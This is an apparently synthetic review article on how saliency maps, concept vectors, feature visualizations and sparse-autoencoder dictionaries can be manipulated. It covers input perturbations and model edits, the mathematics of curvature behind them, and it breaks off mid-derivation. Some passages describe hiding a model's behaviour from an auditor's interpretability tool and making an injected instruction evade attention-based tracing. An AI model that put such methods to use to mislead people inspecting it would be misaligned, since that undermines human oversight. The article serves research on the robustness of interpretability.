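# Manipulated saliency maps, concept vectors and feature visualizations, and what they imply for sparse dictionaries

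## What saliency maps, concept vectors, feature visualizations and sparse dictionaries show

An interpretability method takes a trained neural network and produces something a person can read about how the network works. The output may be a photograph with the important pixels highlighted, a score for how much stripes count towards the answer "zebra", or a list of the themes active inside a language model as it processes a sentence. Here, "explanation" means any output of an interpretability method. People want explanations because a trained network is a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

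Engineers use explanations to find bugs, and some researchers have proposed using them to audit AI systems. Both uses assume that the explanation accurately reflects how the network works. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that this assumption can fail, because an imperceptible change to an image can shift the explanation to a different part of the image without changing the predicted class. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers on such attacks and defences against them. Most of that work concerns image classifiers, so the basic vocabulary comes from there.

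### A classifier, its layers and its gradient

An image classifier is a function that maps a picture to a list of scores, one per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The input x is a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has d = 150,528. Networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, typically distinguish 1,000 classes. S_c(x) is the score of class c on input x.

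The computation runs through a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the picture. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. This function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a given input, the outputs of all the units in a layer form a vector h, the layer's activations. The layers above compute the class scores from h, so S_c is a function of h as well as of x.

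The gradient of S_c with respect to x is a list of d derivatives. Entry i is the rate at which the score changes when x_i changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the simple example f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂) at every input. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient differs from one input to the next, and how quickly it changes (the curvature) matters a great deal for the attacks. One backward pass through the network computes all d derivatives, so gradients take little compute.

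### Four kinds of explanation

A saliency map concerns one input. It gives every input feature, usually every pixel, a score for how much it matters to the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the simplest version to deep image classifiers. Near a given picture x₀ the score is roughly linear, S_c(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at x₀. The map then assigns to the pixel in row i and column j the value

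M(i, j) = the largest |w| among that pixel's three colour channels.

In a saliency map for a photograph classed as "dog", the bright pixels are those where a small change would move the "dog" score most. They don't necessarily lie on the dog. Simonyan and colleagues expected that they would, and used the maps to locate objects with some success, but the formula measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and treating that as "importance" is an interpretation.

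A map made this way is a gradient explanation, and several other methods modify it. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline picture to x, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two pictures. This helps where the score has levelled off and the local gradient is close to zero. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradient entries to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass.

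Pixels are a poor vocabulary for some questions. Someone may want to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, and no single pixel is a stripe. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed asking about one concept at a time. The analyst collects concept examples, say 30 pictures of striped things from a search engine, along with a set of random pictures. The network turns both sets into activations at some chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two clouds of points. Its boundary is a hyperplane, and the concept vector v (or concept activation vector, CAV) is the normal to that hyperplane: the unit-length direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side. The sensitivity of class c to the concept, on input x, is then the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations,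 dotted with the concept vector:

sensitivity(x) = ∇S_c(h) · v.

A positive value means that pushing the activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises the "zebra" score. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) reports the fraction of zebra pictures with a positive value. Only the sign matters, so a barely positive sensitivity counts the same as a large one. The procedure also produces a vector even from two sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against fresh batches of random pictures, and keep a result only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

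Feature visualization concerns one unit, or one direction in a layer, and does not start from any real input. It searches for a picture that activates the unit strongly. The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation a(x) with respect to the picture, changes the picture slightly along that gradient, and repeats. In symbols, it looks for the x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x),

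where R is a penalty on unnatural pictures and λ sets its weight. Simonyan and colleagues used the squared length of the picture as R and a class score as a(x). If the unit is the output for the class "feather", the result may be a picture of feathers, an example from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*.

The penalty is needed because a search without constraints ends in high-frequency noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a viewer, according to *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that set out the standard recipe. Practitioners suppress the noise by blurring the picture or by jittering and rotating it between steps, so the final picture depends on these choices as well as on the unit. One alternative is to collect top-activating examples, the inputs in a real dataset that activate the unit most. These are natural pictures, but they mix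 what activates the unit with whatever accompanies it. If dogs usually appear on grass, the examples will not show whether the unit responds to the dogs or the grass. This is the main argument for synthesising a picture instead.

The attacks repeatedly rely on a difference between synthesised pictures and photographs. Almost every possible combination of pixel values looks like static. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space, called the data manifold, and even the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs falls outside it, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used distances between neighbouring images to estimate that ImageNet photographs vary along only 26 to 43 independent dimensions, out of 150,528 pixel values. The manifold is probably not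 a single smooth surface, since Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found evidence for several disconnected pieces of different dimension. The attacks require only that training examples lie on or near the thin region and almost nowhere else. The training data therefore doesn't determine what the network does far from that region, and someone can change its behaviour there without affecting its accuracy on photographs. Feature visualization starts from noise, so it searches far from the region too.

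A sparse autoencoder (SAE) concerns all the activations of one layer at once, usually in a language model. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the model stores more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the activations and using only a few at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained small networks to find those directions. The encoder turns the activations h into a code z, and a linear decoder rebuilds h from the code:

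z = φ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + b′

The columns of D are the directions the autoencoder has learned, which together form its dictionary. Each entry of z is a latent, which measures how strongly one direction is present. The function φ keeps most latents at zero. It may be ReLU or TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training usually minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the size of the latents. Neither term measures whether the latents are meaningful, but researchers hope that a code with few active latents will be interpretable.

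Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution, the model became less likely to predict "s" as the next token. To label a latent, a person or a language model reads the passages where it is active and writes a description. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model label the first five latents of one dictionary, then scored how well each label predicted the latent's activity on other text. The scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An explanation from an SAE therefore consists of the set of active latents and their labels, and either can be wrong.

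Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have become the common way to interpret the internals of language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides ready-made SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models. Its showcased examples include a latent for online scams and fraudulent emails.

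### Manipulation, and plain error

Baniecki and Biecek write g(f, x) for the explanation that a method g gives of a network f on an input x. Manipulation means changing the explanation while the network's behaviour stays nearly the same. With an input perturbation, a small change turns x into x′ such that

g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) while f(x) ≈ f(x′).

In a model edit, the attacker replaces f with f′ so that g(f, x) ≠ g(f′, x) while f(x) ≈ f′(x) for ordinary inputs x. Adversarial examples, a better-known attack that Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated in 2013, instead change the predicted class by altering a picture imperceptibly.

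The sign ≈ can be read more or less strictly. Ghorbani and colleagues require the same predicted label and a picture that looks identical. Studies of edited networks often report accuracy on a test set, which is a looser standard because two networks with equal accuracy can make their mistakes on different pictures. When the attacker swaps only the concept examples behind a concept vector, the condition holds trivially because the network does not change. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing its behaviour, but their formula describes the opposite failure, in which two units have the same visualization and different behaviour. Either failure can mislead a person who has only the visualization.

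An explanation can also be wrong when nobody has manipulated it. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for the randomized network as for the trained one. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of such tests depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes them on tasks designed to remove confounding factors. This leaves some doubt about the verdict on guided backpropagation, but a map that does not depend on the network still cannot explain it.

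Sparse dictionaries have a similar problem. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which the dictionary directions, or the encoder weights that decide when a latent is active, stayed at or near their random starting values. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard interpretability measure, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. The best of them still had some room to learn, because each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting value fell to 0.8, which allows a learned component 0.6 times the direction's length. Even so, these scores evidently do not reliably distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones.

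A successful attack proves that an explanation can be false while the model's behaviour looks normal, but it does not prove that unmanipulated explanations are false. An explanation that resists attack is not necessarily good either. No edit to the model can change the edge detector's output, so that output cannot explain the model.

### What an attacker might control

How serious an attack is depends on what the attacker has to reach. There are four possibilities.

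- **The input.** Anyone who can submit a picture or a prompt has this much access. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that changing raw text is much easier than intervening on a model's activations.
- **The concept examples.** These come from outside the network, often from an image search, and whoever supplies or alters them influences the concept vector.
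- **The model.** Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup that wants to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator. The startup can change the network as it likes, while the regulator's visualization tool stays fixed.
- **The interpretability tool.** A gradient is a formula and offers little to tamper with beyond the code that computes it. An SAE is itself a trained network. One that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the small language model Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the layer, which comes to about 340 million weights, and many users download such weights instead of training their own.

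The cases are ordered by kind of explanation, and within each kind by how much the attacker must control. Saliency maps come first because their mathematics is simplest and it is easiest to see why the attacks work. Attacks through the input precede attacks through the model. Next come concept vectors, with altered concept examples, and feature visualizations, with two ways of editing the network. Sparse dictionaries come last because they share features with each of the older methods: their latents are computed from an input, their directions resemble concept vectors, and their labels are often based on top-activating examples. They can be attacked through the input, the model or the dictionary itself.

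## Small image changes that rewrite saliency maps

An attacker who can only submit pictures has to meet two conditions: the altered picture must look like the original, and the network must still assign it the same class. Many altered pictures satisfy both, and the attacker searches among them for one with a very different saliency map. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote this search as an optimisation problem. If I(x) is the saliency map of picture x and δ is the change to the picture, the attacker has to

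maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) over δ,

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for x + δ as for x.

‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, so at ε = 8 no value moves by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Ghorbani and colleagues scale every map so that its entries add up to 1. Otherwise, an attacker could make the whole map fainter and count that as a change, although the ranking of the pixels would stay the same. The function D measures how much the map has changed, and Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of it.

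### Three ways to move a saliency map

The top-k attack takes the k highest-scoring pixels of the original map, a set B, and tries to shrink their combined share:

D = −Σ I(x + δ)ᵢ, summed over the pixels i in B.

Suppose a map has four pixels, with scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and k = 2. The set B contains the first two pixels, which together hold 0.8 of the total. If the altered picture's scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the share held by B falls to 0.3 and the other two pixels now rank highest. The attack does not control which pixels gain the lost importance.

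The mass-center attack uses the scores as weights to compute the map's balance point, C(x) = Σ I(x)ᵢⱼ · (i, j), where i and j are a pixel's row and column. D is the distance between the balance points before and after the change. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this measure because the balance point often marks the part of the map that draws a viewer's attention.

An attacker who wants a particular false explanation can use the targeted attack, which raises the share of importance inside a preselected region A of the image. Here D = Σ I(x + δ)ᵢ over the pixels in A.

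The procedure is the same for all three. It starts from the original picture. In each round it computes the gradient of D with respect to the picture, moves every colour value by 0.5 in whichever direction increases D, and pulls any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. After 300 rounds it returns the picture with the largest D among all those produced along the way that still have the original class. A colour value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit of 8 after 16 rounds, so most of the rounds rearrange the change within the limits. The predicted class matters only in the final selection, since D has no term that rewards keeping it. The attack still succeeds, which suggests that changing the map does not usually change the predicted class.

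A plain gradient map is a first derivative of the class score, so the gradient of D involves second derivatives. This is a problem for ReLU networks because ReLU consists of two straight lines, and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The plain gradient is therefore constant within small regions of input space and jumps at their borders, so the gradient of D is zero inside each region and gives no direction to move in. Ghorbani and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, while they compute the steps. When they run the finished image through the original ReLU network, the saliency map there has changed too.

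### Results on 512 photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained classifier, classified correctly. They attacked three kinds of saliency map: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. As a baseline, they added random noise that moved each pixel up or down by ε.

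They compared maps in two main ways. The top-1,000 overlap is the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top 1,000 after the change. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels, and equals 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

Random noise changed the maps a lot by these measures. At ε = 8, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average, for all three kinds of map. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels out of roughly 50,000 would share only about 2%, so the noisy maps were still clearly related to the originals. The top-k and mass-center attacks lowered both measures much further. The predicted class did not change on any picture, and the network's confidence barely changed.

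The two attacks scored about the same on overlap and rank correlation, but the mass-center attack changed the look of the maps more. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also measured how far each map's center of mass moved, which matched the visible change better than the other two measures did. Random noise barely moved the center of mass, because it scrambled small pockets of the map but kept the overall shape. Integrated gradients was the most robust method on all three measures, though the attacks worked against it too. Maps for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, were harder to change than maps for ImageNet.

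The results for the targeted attack are only individual examples, because each picture needs its own target region and an average would mean little. In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph as a trailer truck. A change of size 8 moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck without changing the classification.

It matters what exactly has gone wrong in such a case. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the method has not miscalculated: a gradient map reports how sensitive the score is to tiny changes at one particular picture, and it does so correctly both before and after the attack. A standard accuracy test would not catch the problem either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics behind such maps, describes a common one under the name infidelity. For a map φ and a random disturbance u of the picture, infidelity is the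 average of

(u · φ − (f(x) − f(x − u)))²,

the squared gap between the change in output that the map predicts and the change that occurs. For very small disturbances the raw gradient scores almost perfectly at the original picture and at the altered one. What fails is the step from sensitivity to importance, because two pictures that look the same and receive the same answer for, presumably, much the same reasons can have very different sensitivities.

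### Changing which training examples look responsible

A saliency map answers a question about pixels. Influence functions answer one about the training set: which training examples does this prediction depend on most? The influence of a training example zᵢ on a test picture z is

influence(zᵢ, z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ),

where L is the network's loss, the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to those weights. The formula estimates how the loss on z would change if zᵢ counted slightly more during training.

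Only the factor ∇L(z) depends on the test picture, so the attack is simpler than the ones on saliency maps. Ghorbani and colleagues take the three most influential training examples and compute how their combined influence changes with each colour value of the test picture. They then move every colour value by ε, in a single step, in the direction that reduces that influence. They tested the attack on InceptionNet v3, pre-trained on ImageNet, after retraining its last layer on 1,000 pictures to tell roses from sunflowers. The retrained network was 97.5% accurate on validation pictures.

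Across 200 test pictures, an attack with ε = 8 left an average of only two of the five most influential training examples in the top five. The rankings of the whole training set before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of a slightly larger size, about 10, lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

The near-zero correlation over all the training examples makes it unlikely that, on average, the attack only replaced pictures in the top five with similar ones, which could be harmless. In one case that Ghorbani and colleagues show, the most influential examples for a sunflower image changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, while the network's confidence that the image showed a sunflower increased. The test covered only two classes and a single trained layer.

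### A saliency map of the attacker's choice

The targeted attack on the truck raised the total importance of one region. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and aimed to match every pixel of a saliency map chosen in advance. In their best-known example, the saliency map of the altered photograph spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

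Let h(x) be the saliency map, hᵗ the target map, and g(x) the network's full list of class outputs. The attacker changes the picture x′ by gradient descent to minimise

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps all the outputs where they were, and γ sets the balance between them. After each step, the procedure clamps the image to valid colour values. The second term is stricter than the condition in the previous experiments, where only the top class had to stay the same. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, later combined the two approaches by keeping a limit on the size of the image change and adding an explicit limit on the change in the score.

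Dombrowski and colleagues used a loss with no term for the size of the image change. They compared the altered images with the originals afterwards and describe the changes as hardly perceptible.

The same trouble with second derivatives arises, and Dombrowski and colleagues also solve it with softplus, in a form with an adjustable sharpness β:

softplus_β(t) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βt)).

A larger β brings the curve closer to ReLU. The search raises β from 10 to 100, so that the early steps have a smooth surface to follow and the late steps use a close approximation of the real network. This gives slightly better results than a fixed β but is not essential. For most kinds of map, the search takes 1,500 steps. The final test uses the original ReLU network.

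They attacked six kinds of map. Three come directly from gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. The other three modify the backward pass: guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score back layer by layer according to each unit's contribution) and pattern attribution (which weights the backward pass with patterns learned from data). For each kind, they ran 100 trials on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Each trial took two random ImageNet pictures and changed one to give it the other's map, so that a picture of a dog, for instance, ended up with the saliency map of a cat.

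The predicted class stayed the same in every trial, and the median length of the change in the class probability vector was around 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the maps and the pictures using the structural similarity index, which looks at contrast and structure within small windows, the Pearson correlation and the mean squared error. By all three measures, the new maps were close to their targets and the altered pictures were close to the originals. The attack gave comparable results on three other networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) and also worked on CIFAR-10.

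The similarity figures warrant some caution because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so the saliency maps of two random photographs probably resemble each other somewhat even without manipulation. A moderately high similarity to the target would then be weaker evidence that the manipulation worked than it seems. The map with the written message doesn't have this problem, because no photograph of an animal produces legible text in its saliency map by accident. The side-by-side dog and cat maps are also hard to explain away.

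The attack also worked on guided backpropagation, whose maps had hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. Although these maps barely depend on the trained weights, a tiny change to the image can alter them completely.

### The objection to counting pixels

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the apparent fragility of saliency maps comes from how researchers measure it. Top-k overlap counts a pixel as lost even if the importance has moved by only one pixel, which any viewer would treat as the same place. In their example flower photographs, the top-1,000 overlap after an attack is between 0.04 and 0.45, although the important pixels remain on the flower.

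Their alternative is to count a top pixel as preserved if it lies within w pixels of a top pixel in the other map. They added random noise to ImageNet pictures and compared the maps of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, before and after. With a tolerance of three pixels, the average top-k overlap rose from 0.26 to 0.71 for integrated gradients and from 0.38 to 0.79 for plain gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation was an exception, rising only from 0.10 to 0.25. The top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues also looks weaker under the tolerant measure. On MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, two datasets of small grey pictures, a tolerance of one pixel raised the overlap from about 40% to above 90%.

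Part of this increase is automatic, because a tolerance of three counts a window of 7 × 7 = 49 pixels around every top pixel. A thousand such windows can cover up to 49,000 of the 51,529 pixels in one of these ImageNet pictures, so even two unrelated maps could score highly if their top pixels are spread out. In practice top pixels cluster and their windows overlap, which reduces the coverage, but 0.71 still can't be read as if chance were near zero. The problem is worse for small datasets. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and 100 windows of 3 × 3 could cover 900, so a score above 90% is hard to interpret there without a chance level.

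Kamath and colleagues also showed people flower photographs with two maps, one from the original picture and one from a noisy or attacked version, in random order. By their count, about 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with plain top-k overlap. But this way of counting favors the tolerant measure. An answer went into the 70% if the participant found the maps the same, preferred the map of the altered picture, or found the maps different but both sensible for the photograph, and into the 30% only if the participant preferred the original map. The survey does support the weaker claim that many altered maps still look like reasonable maps of a flower.

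The objection clearly makes the random-noise result weaker evidence, and Ghorbani and colleagues had partly conceded the point when they reported that noise doesn't change the overall shape of a map. The result also depends on the data. Ghorbani and colleagues reported that random noise left under 30% of the top 1,000 pixels of integrated gradients in place on ImageNet, but Kamath and colleagues found that noise of the same size left 82% in place on a dataset of 128-pixel flower photographs. Kamath and colleagues also found that an existing defence, training the network against adversarial examples, made the maps more stable on small datasets but not on ImageNet. There, the overlap for integrated gradients after random noise was 0.19 with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.26 with an ordinary one.

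The objection applies much less to the targeted attacks. Kamath and colleagues tested the top-k attack, the mass-center attack and random noise. When a truck's map moves to a cloud, or a dog's map turns into a cat's, the change is much larger than a shift of a few pixels, and Dombrowski and colleagues did not use top-k overlap to judge their results. However, when Kamath and colleagues rebuilt the top-k attack to optimise the tolerant measure with a one-pixel window, it became weaker, even by that measure. They conclude that moving importance a long way takes a different kind of attack. The loss that Dombrowski and colleagues minimise seems to provide one, since it sets a specific target for every pixel. These results suggest that small random disturbances hurt saliency maps less than the early numbers implied, but that an attacker with access to the network's gradients can still make a map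 show more or less what they want.

Researchers often use attacks to rank explanation methods. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that these rankings confuse the robustness of the method with that of the model, because the results also depend on how vulnerable the model is to adversarial changes. It proposes comparing explanations across inputs that the model treats as similar, without attacking them. This fits the remark by Ghorbani and colleagues that the method computes what it should and the network is the fragile part. The distinction is little help to someone who has to rely on a saliency map, since every map comes from a particular network.

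### Vision transformers and language models

The two original experiments used only convolutional networks. Newer image classifiers are often vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence of vectors. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) note in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that vision transformers already use a smooth activation function, GELU, instead of ReLU. An attacker can therefore differentiate such a network's saliency map directly, without substituting softplus for ReLU.

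Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, removed another requirement, access to the network's weights. Their attacker sees only the predictions and the saliency maps. Given a picture of a dog, the attack

1. finds the class with the second-highest probability, say "cat";
2. takes a picture that the network classifies as "cat" with high confidence, and finds the colour values that its saliency map scores highest;
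3. blends those values faintly into the dog picture at the same positions, with a weight between 3% and 15%.

The attack is a single blending step that uses no search or gradients. On images from 500 ImageNet classes, it changed the maps considerably more than random noise of matching strength. Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on plain gradients, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT, using a ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The transformer was more vulnerable. Confidence in the predicted class mostly changed by less than 5%.

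This makes an attack easier to carry out, but the evidence is weaker than for the older attacks. Pesce and colleagues measure the change by summing the absolute pixel differences between the two maps, so small shifts in position count in full, which Kamath and colleagues object to. The attacker also cannot choose what the new map will show.

Some newer models have heatmaps that do not use gradients. CLIP, for example, places pictures and captions in the same vector space. Its heatmap for the word "bench" scores each patch of a picture by the cosine similarity between the patch's vector and the vector for "bench". In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) altered pictures so that the patch vectors moved towards the vector for a different text, such as "ground", while the classification stayed the same. Classification uses only the vector for the whole picture,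 so an attacker has some freedom to change the patch vectors.

The predictions stayed the same, with no class probability moving by more than 0.004, and the heatmaps changed only moderately. Babadi and Karimipour compare the top patches before and after the attack by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. This ratio was between 0.45 and 0.55 on ImageNet and between 0.73 and 0.87 on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. A ratio of 0.45 means that about 62% of the top patches were still top patches, and 0.87 means about 93%. They claim arbitrary manipulation, which is too strong for these results. A test of the attack's components raises further doubt, because a version without the term that steers the heatmap displaced more of the top patches than the full attack did, although they report the opposite in the text.

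Attention weights provide another kind of map for transformers. They set how much each position in the sequence draws on every other position, and they sum to 1 for each position. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training choices that made gradient maps more stable often did not do the same for attention maps, and could make them less stable. They attribute the difference to the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Defences developed for one kind of map therefore need to be tested separately on the other.

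These attacks are hard to carry out on language models because they require input changes that people don't notice. Every colour value in a picture can change by 8 steps without the picture looking different, but the smallest change to a sentence is a different character or word, which a reader can see. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) therefore drops the fixed limit on the input change and measures how much a text classifier's saliency map changes relative to how much the text changed. A large shift in the map counts as a serious failure after a tiny edit, but not after a rewrite.

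For models that generate text, the evidence is thin and mixed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that existing methods for scoring input tokens give unstable results when someone rephrases the input or changes the settings for choosing the next token. This instability is a practical problem, but a rephrased sentence is a new input, so its correct map might be somewhat different.

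*AttnTrace* (2025) comes closer to the attacks on images. It uses attention weights to find the passage in a language model's input that caused a given output, for instance an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. To test the method, its developers optimised extra text around the malicious passage so that the model would still produce the malicious output while paying the passage little attention. They found it hard to reduce the attention without losing the output. They were testing their own defence with one optimisation method, so a more determined attacker might do better. Still, the difference from the image case makes sense, because the hidden passage has to influence the output to work, which makes it hard to hide from a method that tracks real influence. In the image attacks, the attacker can change which pixels the map highlights without changing the network's answer.

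## Why gradient explanations are fragile: curvature

An attack on a saliency map succeeds when two nearly identical inputs have the same output but very different gradients. A function of two inputs is enough to show how this happens:

g(x) = max(x₁, x₂).

A ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂) exactly, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The points p = (1.00, 0.99) and q = (0.99, 1.00) are 0.014 apart, and the output is 1.00 at both. At p the first input is larger, so only x₁ affects the output under tiny changes, and the gradient is (1, 0). At q the second input is larger, and the gradient is (0, 1). The saliency map therefore assigns all the importance to the first input at p and all of it to the second at q.

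The gradient flips on the line x₁ = x₂, where the ReLU has its kink. Softplus, the smooth stand-in for ReLU that attackers use to compute their steps, rounds off the kink and turns the function into

g_β(x) = (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂)).

At β = 1 the gradients are about (0.5025, 0.4975) at p and (0.4975, 0.5025) at q, so the two maps are nearly the same. At β = 1000, softplus is so close to ReLU that the gradients flip as before. For every β, the output at p equals the output at q.

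A deep ReLU network has a kink wherever one of its units switches on or off, as a sparse autoencoder's latents do at their thresholds. These kinks divide the input space into small linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each one. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, note that the linear region around an image is usually smaller than the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class. An attacker can therefore move the image into a region with a different gradient without changing the prediction.

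### The Hessian and the number of pixels

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility to nonlinearity combined with the large number of pixels. For a smooth score S and a small change δ to the input,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ,

where H is the Hessian, here the d × d table of second derivatives of the score with respect to the input. A linear score w · x has H = 0, so its gradient is w everywhere and no attack can move it. The simplest score whose gradient does change is S = g(w · x), a single weighted sum followed by a smooth nonlinear function g. Its gradient is g′(w · x)w and its Hessian is g″(w · x)wwᵀ. The relative change in entry i of the gradient is then

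(Hδ)ᵢ / (∇S)ᵢ = (w · δ) g″(w · x) / g′(w · x).

An attacker who may change each colour value by at most ε maximises w · δ by moving every value in the direction of its weight's sign, so that δ = ε sign(w). Then w · δ = ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and its d entries are equally large in absolute value, ‖w‖₁ = √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 colour values and 388 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528. Changes that are invisible in any one pixel therefore add up, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and leave w · δ at around ε however many pixels there are. The same factor ‖w‖₁ appears when Ghorbani and colleagues repeat the calculation for influence functions.

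Equal weights give the largest ‖w‖₁ for a given ‖w‖₂. If a single pixel carried all the weight, ‖w‖₁ would be 1 in any dimension. Ghorbani and colleagues cite the greater stability of their CIFAR-10 maps as support for the argument, but this is weak evidence because their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments also used different networks.

A more serious problem is that the one-layer model cannot separate an attack on the explanation from an attack on the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ε sign(w) is also the change that moves the score most. If the attacker keeps w · x fixed to protect the prediction, the gradient stays fixed too. The relative change is also the same for every entry of the gradient, so a map scaled to add up to 1, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, would not change at all. The model shows how small changes accumulate over many pixels, but not how an attacker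 can change the map while preserving the prediction.

A second layer supplies what is missing. With h hidden units, the score is S = Σ vⱼ g(wⱼ · x) and its gradient is

∇S = Σ vⱼ g′(wⱼ · x) wⱼ,

a mixture of the weight vectors wⱼ in proportions that depend on x. An attacker can now raise the contribution of one unit and lower that of another, which leaves the score where it was and changes the mixture. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the weight vectors are at right angles to each other and work out which step of a given length changes the gradient most. The answer is a step along a single weight vector, the one with the largest |vⱼ g″(wⱼ · x)| · ‖wⱼ‖². The step that changes the score most follows the gradient, so it mixes all the weight vectors. If 100 units contribute equally to the gradient, the two steps are about 84 degrees apart.

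They also measured this angle in a real network for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe the two directions as orthogonal. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle, so the measurement shows only that the directions are unrelated. That is enough for the argument, because an attacker then need not change the prediction much to change the map.

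### The curvature theorem

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same freedom geometrically. An attack that keeps the output constant moves the image within a level surface, the set of all inputs with the same output. (For gradient maps, only the output of the winning class matters, and g stands for that output here.) Contour lines on a hiking map are level sets of the height. Just as the steepest way up a hill is at right angles to the contour line, the gradient of g is at right angles to the level surface. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the unit normal,

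n(x) = ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖,

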